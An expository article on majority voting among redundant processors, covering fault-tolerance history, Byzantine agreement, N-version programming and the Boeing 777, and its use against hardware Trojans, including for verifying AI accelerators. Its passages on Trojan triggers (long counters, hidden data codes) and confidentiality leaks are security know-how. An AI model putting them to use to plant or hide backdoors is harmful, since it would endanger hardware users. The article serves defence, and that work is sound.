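# Redundant processors with majority voting and lock-step execution as protection against a compromised component

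## What the scheme is and what it protects against

A computer that uses redundant processing with majority voting runs the same instructions on several processors, compares their outputs, and acts only on an output that enough of them share. This prevents any single processor from controlling what the computer does. Engineers first used this design to keep machines running when parts broke, and security researchers later used it to protect against sabotaged processors.

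A small version has three processors, bought from three makers, that share one memory. All three receive the same program and the same data. None of them has a direct line to the memory. Each sends its requests, such as "fetch the next instruction" or "write 12 to address 400", to a small circuit called the voter, and the voter passes on the request that two or more of them share. Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, in *SAFER PATH* (2012), describe a prototype along these lines that they built at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. Their processors were all copies of one design on a single programmable chip, so the prototype demonstrates the voting and leaves the effect of buying from different makers untested. If b0, b1 and b2 are the three requests, their rule is:

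- pass on b0 if b0 = b1 or b0 = b2;
- otherwise pass on b1 if b1 = b2;
- otherwise pass on nothing.

Suppose the program has added 5 and 7 and must store the result at address 400. Processors A and C send "write 12 to address 400", but processor B sends "write 13 to address 400". The voter finds that A differs from B but matches C, so it passes only A's request to the memory, which stores 12. The voter compares the whole request, so it also rejects B's request if B sends the right number to the wrong address. If all three requests differ, the voter in the Australian prototype cancels the memory access and resets the processors.

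In lock-step execution, two or more processors run the same instructions in step while a circuit continuously compares their outputs. In the prototype, voting happened in real time without slowing memory access, and the software needed no changes.

### Why three and not two

With only two processors, the comparing circuit is a comparator, which can detect that the outputs differ but not which one is right. The device can then only stop, or restart both processors and try again. With a third processor, a majority vote gives the correct output as long as at most one of the three is wrong. Engineers call this three-processor arrangement triple modular redundancy (TMR).

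According to Fred Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), a device needs at least 2t + 1 processors to survive t bad ones, even if the bad ones are malicious and collude. The remaining t + 1 good processors are then a majority whatever the bad ones do. Surviving one bad processor therefore takes three processors, and surviving two takes five. With only 2t, the good and bad processors could split evenly, and the voter, like a comparator, could detect the disagreement but not identify which side was right.

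Schneider also gives a lower count of t + 1 processors, which is enough if a broken processor always stops and the others can detect this, because any output that appears is then correct. No one can rely on a sabotaged processor to fail this way, since the saboteur chooses how it misbehaves.

Designers can also require more than a majority. Under a k-of-n rule, an action goes ahead only if at least k of the n processors agree on it. Two of three is a majority rule, while three of three requires unanimity, as does a pair of processors with a comparator. Raising k makes it harder for compromised processors to force a wrong action but easier for them to block a correct one.

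### Accidents, design flaws and sabotage

A wrong output can have very different causes. The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it is dormant until it produces one. In the example above, the wrong 13 inside processor B is an error, and whatever put it there is the fault. The device as a whole does not fail, because the voter discards the 13.

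Some faults have natural causes, such as circuit wear, radiation or a spike in the power supply. Voting protects well against these faults because they usually affect one processor at a time. If each of three processors independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing over some period, the chance that two or more fail is about three in a million. Natural faults are not always independent, however, since a burst of electromagnetic radiation can upset several components at once.

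A design flaw is present in every copy of a processor. If three identical processors trigger it together, they will produce the same wrong output, and the voter will pass it on as unanimous. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Microprocessor makers keep finding such flaws after production starts, and they publish lists of them, called "errata", throughout a processor's life. The usual remedy is diversity, which means using processors with different designs, tools, makers or factories, chosen so that they do not share flaws.

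In sabotage, a person decides what goes wrong and when. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip. *Diversity for Microelectronics Lifecycle Security* (Hamlet, Mayo and colleagues, 2018) explains that a Trojan typically has a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, which does the harm. A payload may be as simple as inverting one signal. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a study of how to locate Trojans in chip designs, sorts their effects into changed function, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance. Designers, design tools and factories can introduce Trojans. Some need no extra circuitry, only a small change to the chemistry of existing transistors.

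A Trojan differs from an ordinary mistake in having a trigger. Waksman and Sethumadhavan observe in *Tamper Evident Microprocessors* (2010) that routine testing would probably reveal a backdoor that is always active, so a careful attacker keeps it off until it is needed. They describe two ways to do this.

The simpler way is a clock, a counter that goes up by one on every processor cycle and opens the backdoor when it reaches its limit. A 40-bit counter takes 2^40 cycles, about 1.1 trillion, which is roughly 18 minutes at 1 GHz (a billion cycles a second). Random tests during design rarely run longer than millions of cycles, and ten million cycles last a hundredth of a second at that speed. A tester could trigger this counter by running the finished chip for an hour, but each extra bit doubles the wait, so a 50-bit counter takes about 13 days and a 60-bit counter more than 36 years.

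The other way to trigger a Trojan is with a code hidden in the data. The Trojan might activate when an instruction stores one particular value at one particular address. On a 64-bit processor there are 2^128 such pairs, so a random test has practically no chance of hitting the right one. Unlike with a counter, the attacker must be able to run software on the device, or feed data into it, at the chosen moment.

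Hamlet and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody can prove a modern digital design free of Trojans, or test it exhaustively. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys countermeasures from design through to manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Voting is meant to keep a Trojan's effects out of the result even if the Trojan is present and active.

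The voter only compares outputs, so if one processor wrongly outputs 13 and the other two output 12, it selects 12 whatever caused the error. This supports the argument by Hamlet and colleagues that, if any departure from the intended behaviour counts as a fault, it makes no difference whether the source is natural, accidental or malicious. But the source does affect how likely two processors are to be wrong together. Random faults seldom produce the same wrong output in two processors at the same step, whereas an attacker who controls two of the three can make them do so. Lock-step makes this easier, because counters in processors that run in step reach their limit on the same cycle. The figure of three in a million therefore does not apply to such an attack.

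The cause of a disagreement also matters to anyone responding to it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper on how rival states could check each other's AI hardware, points out that a mismatch does not show whether cheating, a cosmic ray or a software error produced it. Treating every mismatch as an attack would overwhelm the system with false alarms, while dismissing mismatches as malfunctions would give an attacker a ready excuse.

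### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Avižienis and colleagues define integrity as the absence of improper alterations to a system, availability as readiness for correct service, and confidentiality as the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information. For a device that votes, these mean that its outputs are right, that it keeps working, and that its secrets stay inside. Voting helps with each to a different degree, as some of the backdoors that Waksman and Sethumadhavan list show.

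One of their backdoors attacks integrity by switching off memory protection, the check that keeps a program out of memory it has no right to use. Voting deals with this well because if only the altered processor requests forbidden memory, the request never reaches the memory. To get a wrong output through a two-of-three vote, an attacker needs two processors to send the same wrong output at the same step.

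Another shuts the processor down when a timer runs out, which is an attack on availability. Under a two-of-three rule, the remaining two processors still match and the device keeps working, but a further disagreement would leave it with no majority. If the rule requires all processors to agree, the first shutdown stops the device, so each added processor is another that an attacker could use to stop it.

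Majority voting protects confidentiality least. Waksman and Sethumadhavan describe a memory system that sends each item of data to a second, "shadow" address as well as the proper one. A voter blocks that copy if only one processor makes the extra request. But all three processors still read all the data, so a Trojan in any one of them can leak it by routes that bypass the voter. Hamlet and colleagues describe Trojans that encode secret data in a chip's power consumption or the temperature of its pins. *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) also notes that information can still leak under majority voting.

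### What has to be true for the vote to work

The scheme depends on identical inputs and deterministic execution to keep uncompromised processors in agreement. It also depends on a sound voter and on the compromise of one processor being independent of the compromise of others. Without both, agreement is weak evidence that the output is correct.

Schneider requires that the processors start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order. Order matters because many operations do not commute. If a stored number is 5, doubling it and then adding one gives 11, while adding one and then doubling gives 12. Two honest processors that received these commands in different orders would disagree from then on.

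Determinism means that the outputs depend only on the sequence of inputs, not on timing or anything else in the system. Schneider gives the example of a program that reads a sensor and adjusts a machine. If each processor reads the sensor in its own loop, the readings happen at slightly different moments, and even uncompromised processors send different adjustments. His solution is to have a separate process read the sensor and send the value to the program as an ordinary input. This creates a new weak point, because a false reading from that process reaches every processor, and the vote cannot catch it. Diversity can also make voting harder when the voter compares outputs on every cycle, because the processors must then match in timing as well as in results, and chips from different makers may not.

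Independent compromise is the hardest condition to establish, because the voting does not test for it. A Trojan in a design file is present in every chip made from that file, so three copies of one design don't protect against it. Beaumont and colleagues assume independent design vendors, different design tools and separate factories with different manufacturing processes, so that only large-scale collusion could put the same Trojan, or cooperating ones, into several processors. Using three different brands does not establish this independence, because chip makers commonly include circuit designs bought from other companies, and two of them may have bought the same one.

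Anyone who controls the voter controls the device, so the voter and its wiring form the trusted computing base (TCB), the parts that must be sound for the whole to be secure. The argument for the scheme is that these parts can be small enough to check. In the Australian prototype, the trusted logic for three processors took up 359 of the programmable chip's basic logic elements, compared with 2,516 for a single processor. Beaumont and colleagues also ran a separate output line from the memory to each processor, so that processors voting together had no direct link to one another. Their design does not protect the memory itself.

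### Cost, and the interest from AI verification

Waksman and Sethumadhavan considered having several designers each build a processor and accepting the most common output, but rejected the scheme for microprocessors. It needs a larger design team and more verification, and the resulting processor is slower and uses more power. These are strong objections for a fast general-purpose chip, but weaker for a small processor with a narrow job.

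Designers of AI verification want to check what AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, are used for, in a setting where rival states may not trust any one supplier's hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes placing a small, auditable "guarantee processor" beside each accelerator. One of its options for guarding against backdoors is to buy several of these processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and compare the outputs. Speed is less of an obstacle here because a separate processor for governance needs much less performance than the AI chip itself, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

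## 1950s to 1980s: voting among processors that fail at random or disagree

### Reliable results from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could give reliable results if every part sometimes malfunctions. He presented the problem in 1952 lectures at the California Institute of Technology, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. In his model, each part has a fixed probability ε of giving the wrong output each time it operates.

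Without correction, such errors build up. If a one-bit memory must renew its contents on every cycle and errs on average once in a thousand cycles, the chance that it holds the correct bit falls to about 57% after a thousand cycles and approaches 50% after many more.

Von Neumann's remedy was to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the result that most of them give. His voter, which he called a "majority organ", had three inputs and was as unreliable as every other part. Suppose each of three machines is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong is 3η² − 2η³. The voter adds errors of its own, so the chance of a wrong output is:

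ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Over the many such votes in a long computation, the error rate settles slightly above ε if ε is below 1/6. With voters that err 1% of the time, for example, it settles at about 1.03%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts to 50% and the output becomes worthless. Voting can never bring the error rate below that of the last voter, because the output comes directly from that voter.

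A whole computer needs more reliable parts than the 1/6 limit suggests, because many of those parts have to compute as well as vote. Von Neumann's general construction required ε to be below 0.73%, and it roughly tripled the number of parts for each consecutive step of the computation. A computation of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76 parts, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

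He also described multiplexing, a method that needs fewer components and replaces each wire with a large bundle of wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, extra circuits push the percentage of wires carrying a signal back towards 0% or 100%. Von Neumann considered a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds and erring 0.5% of the time. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need bundles of about 14,000 wires, which he judged impractical with the technology of the time.

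### Three units and a perfect voter

Engineers got more practical results by assuming better parts. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) studied computers for space and military use that nobody could repair during operation. They considered parts that fail permanently, and voters that are much more reliable than the units they compare. They wrote that a typical application might need a 95% chance of working for about 100 hours, roughly the mean time to failure of existing machines. Without redundancy, every component would have to last about twenty times longer to achieve that.

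Let R be the probability that one unit works throughout the mission. Assume that the units fail independently and that the voter never fails. A three-unit system then works in either of two cases:

- all three units work, which has probability R³;
- exactly two work, which has probability 3R²(1 − R), because any one of the three could be the failed unit.

Adding these gives the reliability of TMR:

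R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

For R = 0.9, this is 3 × 0.81 − 2 × 0.729 = 0.972, so the chance of failure falls from 10% to 2.8%. The proportional gain is larger for more reliable units. At R = 0.99, the chance of failure falls from 1% to about 0.03%.

For R = 0.4, the formula gives 0.48 − 0.128 = 0.352, so three units with a perfect voter are less reliable than one unit alone. The difference in reliability between the TMR system and a single unit is R(1 − R)(2R − 1), which is zero at R = 0.5 and negative below that. If each unit is more likely to fail than to work, a majority of them is even more likely to fail.

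Mission length therefore matters, because R falls over time. If units fail at a constant rate, R drops below one half after about 0.69 of a unit's mean time to failure, and from then on a single unit is more likely than the trio to still be working. The trio also has a shorter average life than a single unit. On average, the first failure comes after a third of a unit's mean time to failure and the second after another half of that time, so the trio lasts five-sixths as long as one unit. TMR therefore suits missions that are short compared with the life of the parts, or devices whose failed units can be replaced.

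### Splitting the machine into stages

Lyons and Vanderkulk wanted their computer to run for its full mean time to failure. A single machine has a 37% chance of lasting that long, and triplicating the whole machine lowers that chance to 31%. They solved this by dividing the computer into many small modules, triplicating each one, and taking a majority vote after every module.

Suppose the adder fails in copy A and the multiplier fails in copy B. If the three copies run as complete computers with one vote at the end, two of them are bad and the system fails. If the system votes after each module, copies B and C outvote the bad adder, and copies A and C outvote the bad multiplier. The system then fails only if two copies of the same module fail.

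With m equally reliable modules and perfect voters, the formula becomes:

(3r² − 2r³)^m, where r = R^(1/m) is the reliability of one module

With 60 modules, the 37% machine reaches 95%.

Voters can fail too, which limits how finely it is worth splitting the machine. A system of three units, each with reliability R, and a single voter with reliability V has an overall reliability of V(3R² − 2R³). If R = 0.9, the voter's reliability must be above about 0.926, or the system is less reliable than one unit.

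Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated the voters as well. Each voter receives the outputs of all three copies of a module and feeds only one copy of the next module. A broken voter spoils only that copy, and the following vote corrects the error. In the formula, Vr replaces r because each copy now depends on its own voter as well as its own circuits. Something at the end of the chain still has to turn three signals into one action, so von Neumann's point about the last voter applies there.

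As m grows, the losses from extra voters eventually outweigh the gain from smaller modules. Reliability is highest when each module is about as likely to fail as the voting circuits that feed it. For the 37% machine with voting circuits at V = 0.999, reliability peaks at 98.8% with about 1,000 modules, but the computer is then six times its original size because it contains as much voting circuitry as computing circuitry. With 67 modules, reliability is still 95% and the computer is 3.2 times its original size.

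Real computers don't divide so neatly. One timing generator may drive many modules, and voting on its signal at each of them adds many voters. Lyons and Vanderkulk simulated component failures in several versions of a hypothetical computer. In one version, they triplicated everything but left some signals without votes. In another, they kept single copies of the modules whose outputs had no vote. A mixed version, in which they decided module by module whether to triplicate, was more reliable than either. Triplicating a part without voting on its output can make the computer less reliable, because one failed copy may disable everything downstream in its channel.

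### The Saturn V computer

IBM applied these ideas in the Launch Vehicle Digital Computer, which guided the Saturn V moon rocket. A single set of equipment could not make the rocket's complex guidance and control system reliable enough, according to *Application of redundancy in the Saturn 5 guidance and control system*. IBM split the computer's logic into seven modules, including the arithmetic unit and the timing circuits, and built three copies of each module and of the voters between them.

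The designers estimated, by calculation and simulation, that the computer's logic and memory had a 99.6% chance of working for 250 hours, compared with 95.5% for the same logic without triplication. The formulas above show roughly how much the division into seven stages helps. With perfect voters and equal modules, triplicating a machine with a 95.5% chance of working as a whole would leave a 0.6% chance of failure, while splitting it into seven triplicated stages would reduce that to about 0.09%. The computer's estimated 0.4% chance of failure is higher, but it also covers the memory.

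NASA's *Redundancy*, a chapter of the design guide *Spaceborne Digital Computer Systems* (1971), describes the triplicated logic as about twenty times more reliable than a single version over 250 hours, with about three and a half times as many components. These estimates come from models that treat failures as independent, so they don't cover a design error present in all three copies.

The memory used two copies instead of three. Each stored word carried a parity bit, an extra bit set so that the number of ones in the word was always odd. If one memory returned a word with an even number of ones, the computer switched to the other memory and used its copy to repair the first. Two copies were enough because the parity bit, unlike a comparator, usually showed which copy was wrong.

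Voting hides failures. If one of three copies is already broken at launch, the outputs still look correct, but the system needs both remaining copies to work. At R = 0.9, the probability that both work is only 0.81, which is worse than a single unit. IBM therefore added "disagreement detectors", circuits that signalled whenever a voter's inputs differed, and engineers used them to find hidden faults before launch. For longer missions, NASA also described switching out a good copy together with the first bad one. The last copy then runs alone, and it is more likely to survive than two copies are to both survive.

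Apollo's command module and lunar module each had a single guidance computer because of strict weight limits, according to Lala and Harper's *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (1994). Instead of redundancy, Apollo's engineers relied on strict quality control and simple circuits, all built from one type of logic gate. The computers had no recorded permanent failures in more than 100,000 hours of operation.

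### A component that sends different values to different processors

All these calculations assume that working units agree, which requires identical inputs. But each input comes from a single component, such as a sensor or a clock, and a faulty component may send 12 to one processor and 13 to another. Two working processors then compute different outputs, and the vote can fail even though only one component is faulty.

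Researchers at SRI, an institute in California, encountered this problem while working on SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), an experimental computer for controlling aircraft. Pease, Shostak and Lamport analysed it in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). By Lamport's account, people working on SIFT had formulated the problem before he joined SRI, and engineers had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

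In 1982 the same three researchers, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, explained the problem through a story. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, several generals surround an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. Lamport had noticed how much attention another computing problem got because it was told as a story about philosophers at a table. Engineers now call a fault that makes a unit send conflicting information to different parts of a system a "Byzantine fault".

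In the story, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

- all loyal lieutenants follow the same order;
- if the commander is loyal, they follow the order he sent.

In a computer, the commander is whichever component supplies the input, the lieutenants are the processors that use it, and a traitor is a faulty component.

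### Why three units are not enough

Lamport and colleagues showed that with one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor can defeat any procedure that uses ordinary messages, in which a sender can say anything.

1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1, "He said retreat." Lieutenant 1 must still attack, because the commander is loyal.
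2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and truthfully reports, "He said retreat."
3. Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages in both situations: "attack" from the commander and "he said retreat" from his colleague. He cannot tell who is lying, so he must act the same way in both, and attack.
4. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports.
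5. When the commander is the traitor, therefore, Lieutenant 1 attacks and Lieutenant 2 retreats. Both are loyal, but they have followed different orders.

Sending more messages does not help, because the traitor can keep lying consistently. The researchers warned readers to distrust such informal arguments, which had led to false results before, and cited the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof.

More generally, tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so four for one traitor and seven for two. Suppose a procedure allowed 3m generals to tolerate m traitors. Three generals could then each simulate m of them. If one of the three were a traitor, at most m of the simulated generals would be traitors, and the procedure would still work. But that would solve the three-general problem, which has no solution.

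Approximate agreement requires as many processors as exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues showed this for generals who only need to attack within ten minutes of one another. The result matters for processors that try to keep their clocks close together.

### How four units can agree

Four units can tolerate one fault by adding a round of messages. One unit, the commander, sends a value to the other three, the lieutenants. Each lieutenant forwards the value it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it has.

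Suppose the commander is a sensor that sends 12 to processors A, B and C. If C is faulty, it may report to the others that it received 13. A then has its own 12, B's 12 and C's 13, and takes the majority value, 12. B does the same.

If the sensor is faulty instead, it might send 12 to A, 13 to B and 14 to C. The processors all work correctly and pass these values to one another, so each holds 12, 13 and 14. No value has a majority, so all three use the same preset value. That value may be far from what the sensor should have measured, but the processors' outputs will still match. To get a correct reading despite a faulty sensor, the system needs several sensors as well.

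This procedure requires wiring that delivers messages between healthy units unaltered and lets the receiver identify each sender and detect a missing message. To tolerate two or more faults, the units have to repeat the exchange within smaller groups, and the number of messages grows quickly.

Lamport and colleagues explained why connecting all the processors to one input wire does not guarantee that they read the same value. A faulty sensor can put out a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. As in Schneider's sensor example, processors can also get different values from a working source, for instance if two of them read a clock just as it advances.

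Signatures are another solution, provided that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature and anyone can check it. A disloyal lieutenant then cannot invent an order from a loyal commander. If a disloyal commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants will discover this when they exchange them. Both will then hold the same pair of orders and can apply the same preset rule, such as "retreat if the orders conflict". Three generals are therefore enough to handle one traitor. A processor that fails at random is very unlikely to produce a valid signature, but protection against a saboteur requires proper cryptography and keys that are kept secret.

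### Two tasks with different minimum numbers

The requirement of 3m + 1 units is consistent with Schneider's result that 2m + 1 processors are enough to survive m bad ones, because the two numbers apply to different tasks.

Schneider's number applies to voting on outputs, when the healthy processors already share the same inputs and a working voter receives every output. Conflicting messages do no harm in this case. In a group of three, a bad processor could send 13 to one voter and 14 to another, but each voter would also receive 12 from both healthy processors and would pass on 12.

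Agreeing on an input is harder because the value comes from a single source. If that source is faulty, the healthy processors do not yet share an answer that could outvote it.

| Task | Units needed for m faults | One fault | Two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on outputs, with identical inputs and a sound voter | 2m + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Agree on an input from one unit, without signatures | 3m + 1 | 4 | 7 |
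| Agree on inputs with signatures, then vote on outputs | 2m + 1 | 3 | 5 |

With signatures, the agreement step alone works for any number of traitors. The last row still lists 2m + 1 units because healthy processors must form a majority when the voter compares their outputs.

The number of units required for agreement on an input includes the unit that supplies it. A separate sensor and three processors make four units, so the processors can tolerate one fault among the four if they exchange their readings. If one of the three processors supplies the value, such as the time on its own clock, only three units take part, and one faulty processor can prevent the other two from agreeing.

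A device can avoid this problem if its processors receive all their inputs from one source that its designers trust. That source then joins the voter in the trusted computing base. Exchanging inputs reduces the reliance on a single source but requires links between the processors, which Beaumont and colleagues deliberately left out of their prototype.

### From theory to aircraft

Aircraft designers met these problems before they had a theory for them. Lala and Harper write that early designers often equated redundancy with fault tolerance, and that it was easy to end up with a redundant system less reliable than a single computer. They also describe how later designers dealt with inputs and timing:

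- In 1976, NASA fitted an F-8 research aircraft with three computers whose outputs had to match bit for bit. A triplicated interface unit took elaborate measures to give them consistent sensor values.
- The Space Shuttle used four main computers, which exchanged certain critical inputs in two rounds. The theory calls for doing this with every input.
- The F-16 fighter had four loosely synchronised channels whose outputs matched only approximately. Its engineers struggled to set a threshold that caught real faults without causing false alarms.

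The research computers SIFT and FTMP were early designs that fully met the requirements for tolerating Byzantine faults. By 1994, according to Lala and Harper, designers handled independent hardware faults so well that common-cause failures had become the main reason correctly designed computers of this type failed.

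## 1977 to the 1990s: different designs against shared flaws

### Why identical copies fail together

Identical copies can outvote a random fault in one of them, but not a flaw in their common design. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) collects examples from aerospace. The Ariane 5 rocket had two inertial reference systems, which track a vehicle's position and motion, with identical hardware and software. A number grew too large for the software to handle, and the active unit shut down, as its designers intended. The backup had already shut down for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. In 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei, which disabled its thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end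 of the runway. The software had run on more than 8.7 million flights without this problem.

Hamlet and colleagues compare such shared flaws to a Trojan in a design file, which also reaches every copy. But a saboteur can choose what triggers a Trojan, whereas the A330's flaw depended on a rare coincidence.

### N-version programming

In 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming as a remedy for shared flaws in software. Several teams receive the same specification, and each writes a program from it without talking to the others. The computer runs all N programs on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority output. Chen and Avižienis hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes.

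By the mid-1980s, some transport systems used two versions of a program, according to Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways' signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed. Both systems needed a safe state to fall back on because they had only two versions.

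Some advocates thought voting would also make software cheaper, because each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. Testers could also compare the outputs of two versions on many inputs without working out the right answers themselves. One suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. These ideas all depended on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input.

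### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. They gave 27 students the specification for a simple anti-missile program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They worked separately, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

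The researchers then ran every program on a million new random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's, or if it crashed.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 tests, but this happened in 1,255. Three or more failed together in 704 tests, when fewer than one such test would be expected. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

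Some programs' failures overlapped almost completely. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them. Program 7 failed in 71 tests, and programs 12 and 14 also failed in all 71, so a vote among the three could not have given a fully correct result in any of those tests.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different result in borderline cases because of rounding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these values. Knight and Leveson did not think that the specification had caused these errors. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

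The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent for this problem. They advised against relying on N-version programming where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

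### The dispute over the result

Avižienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. They considered the problem too small, the testing inadequate and the development process too casual, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs for independence on 921,000 inputs and came to the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

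Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson had counted the system as failed whenever a majority of its programs failed, even if their errors differed. They replied that a system that gives no output when it should has also failed. The distinction matters for a device that can safely stop. If two programs give the same wrong output, the device loses integrity, but if they give different wrong outputs, the voter has no majority and the device loses only availability.

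The experiment also showed that diversity helps. The average failure rate was 0.07% for one program and 0.004% for a vote among three, so voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600.

The argument continued for decades. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the method's reliability a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Michael Lyu had been one of the original critics. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest has recently revived because language models make extra versions cheap to write. However, versions all written by one model again have a common author.

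### Some inputs are hard for every team

A year before the experiment appeared in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs written by teams that never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of all possible teams whose program would fail on it. Programs fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input. If some inputs are harder than others, one program's failure suggests that the input is hard, so other programs are more likely to fail on it too.

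Let p be the average of θ over all inputs, which is the failure rate of a typical program. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals:

p² + the variance of θ

Independence would give only p². The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs.

Suppose that every team's program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and that one program in ten fails on each remaining input. A typical program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. Two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the one in a million expected if failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs fails on 0.028% of inputs, compared with 0.0003% under independence.

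Adding versions can compensate for shared flaws, but it may take many. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, at most a tenth of teams failed on any given input, and the average failure rate was 0.02%. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently.

If more than half of all teams would fail on an input, adding versions makes the vote on that input more likely to be wrong. Such inputs limit the reliability that any number of versions can achieve. In another example, the failure rate was lowest with seven versions and rose when more were added. Eckhardt and Lee invented these distributions for illustration because almost no measurements of θ existed.

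Their averages also assume that inputs arrive at random. An attacker who knows which inputs are hard and can feed data to the device can send those inputs repeatedly. A rare shared flaw may therefore be acceptable in a machine that faces only accidents but not in one that faces an adversary.

Two particular programs can also fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided they fail on entirely different inputs. Designers can try to achieve this by deliberately making the versions different. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website. It found that using different languages made programs more diverse. For example, programmers were more likely to get a certain kind of loop wrong in C than in Pascal. The study also found that multiple versions helped less as the individual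 programs became more reliable.

### The Boeing 777 flight computer

Boeing applied diversity to hardware in the 777 airliner, whose computers turn the pilots' control movements into electrical commands for the wing and tail surfaces. Ashmore and colleagues, drawing on papers by Boeing's Y. C. Yeh, describe three identically designed primary flight computers, or channels. Each channel contains three "lanes" with different processors: an Intel 80486, a Motorola 68040 and an AMD 29050. Each type of processor needs its own compiler, the program that translates source code into its instructions. According to FlightGlobal, each lane also has its own power supply and connection to the aircraft's data network.

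Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, explains how the nine lanes produce one command:

1. All three lanes in a channel perform the same calculation, but normally only one of them, the master, transmits.
2. The lanes compare their outputs. If one is wrong, the other two declare it failed.
3. Each channel compares its own command with those of the other two channels and sends the middle value to the electronics that move the control surfaces.

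If the three channels calculate 12.0, 12.1 and 13.0 degrees, for example, all of them send 12.1. Using the middle value allows for slight differences between channels because their results don't have to match exactly. It also limits the damage from one bad channel, since the middle value always falls within the range of the two good ones.

The extra hardware also keeps the aircraft available. An airline may operate a 777 for ten days with two of the nine lanes out of service, provided the two are in different channels, or for one day with a whole channel out.

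If the 80486 has a design flaw that corrupts a calculation, the flaw affects one lane in every channel, and the other two lanes in each channel outvote it. The same applies to a flaw in one of the compilers. Three identical channels with a single type of processor would not have this protection.

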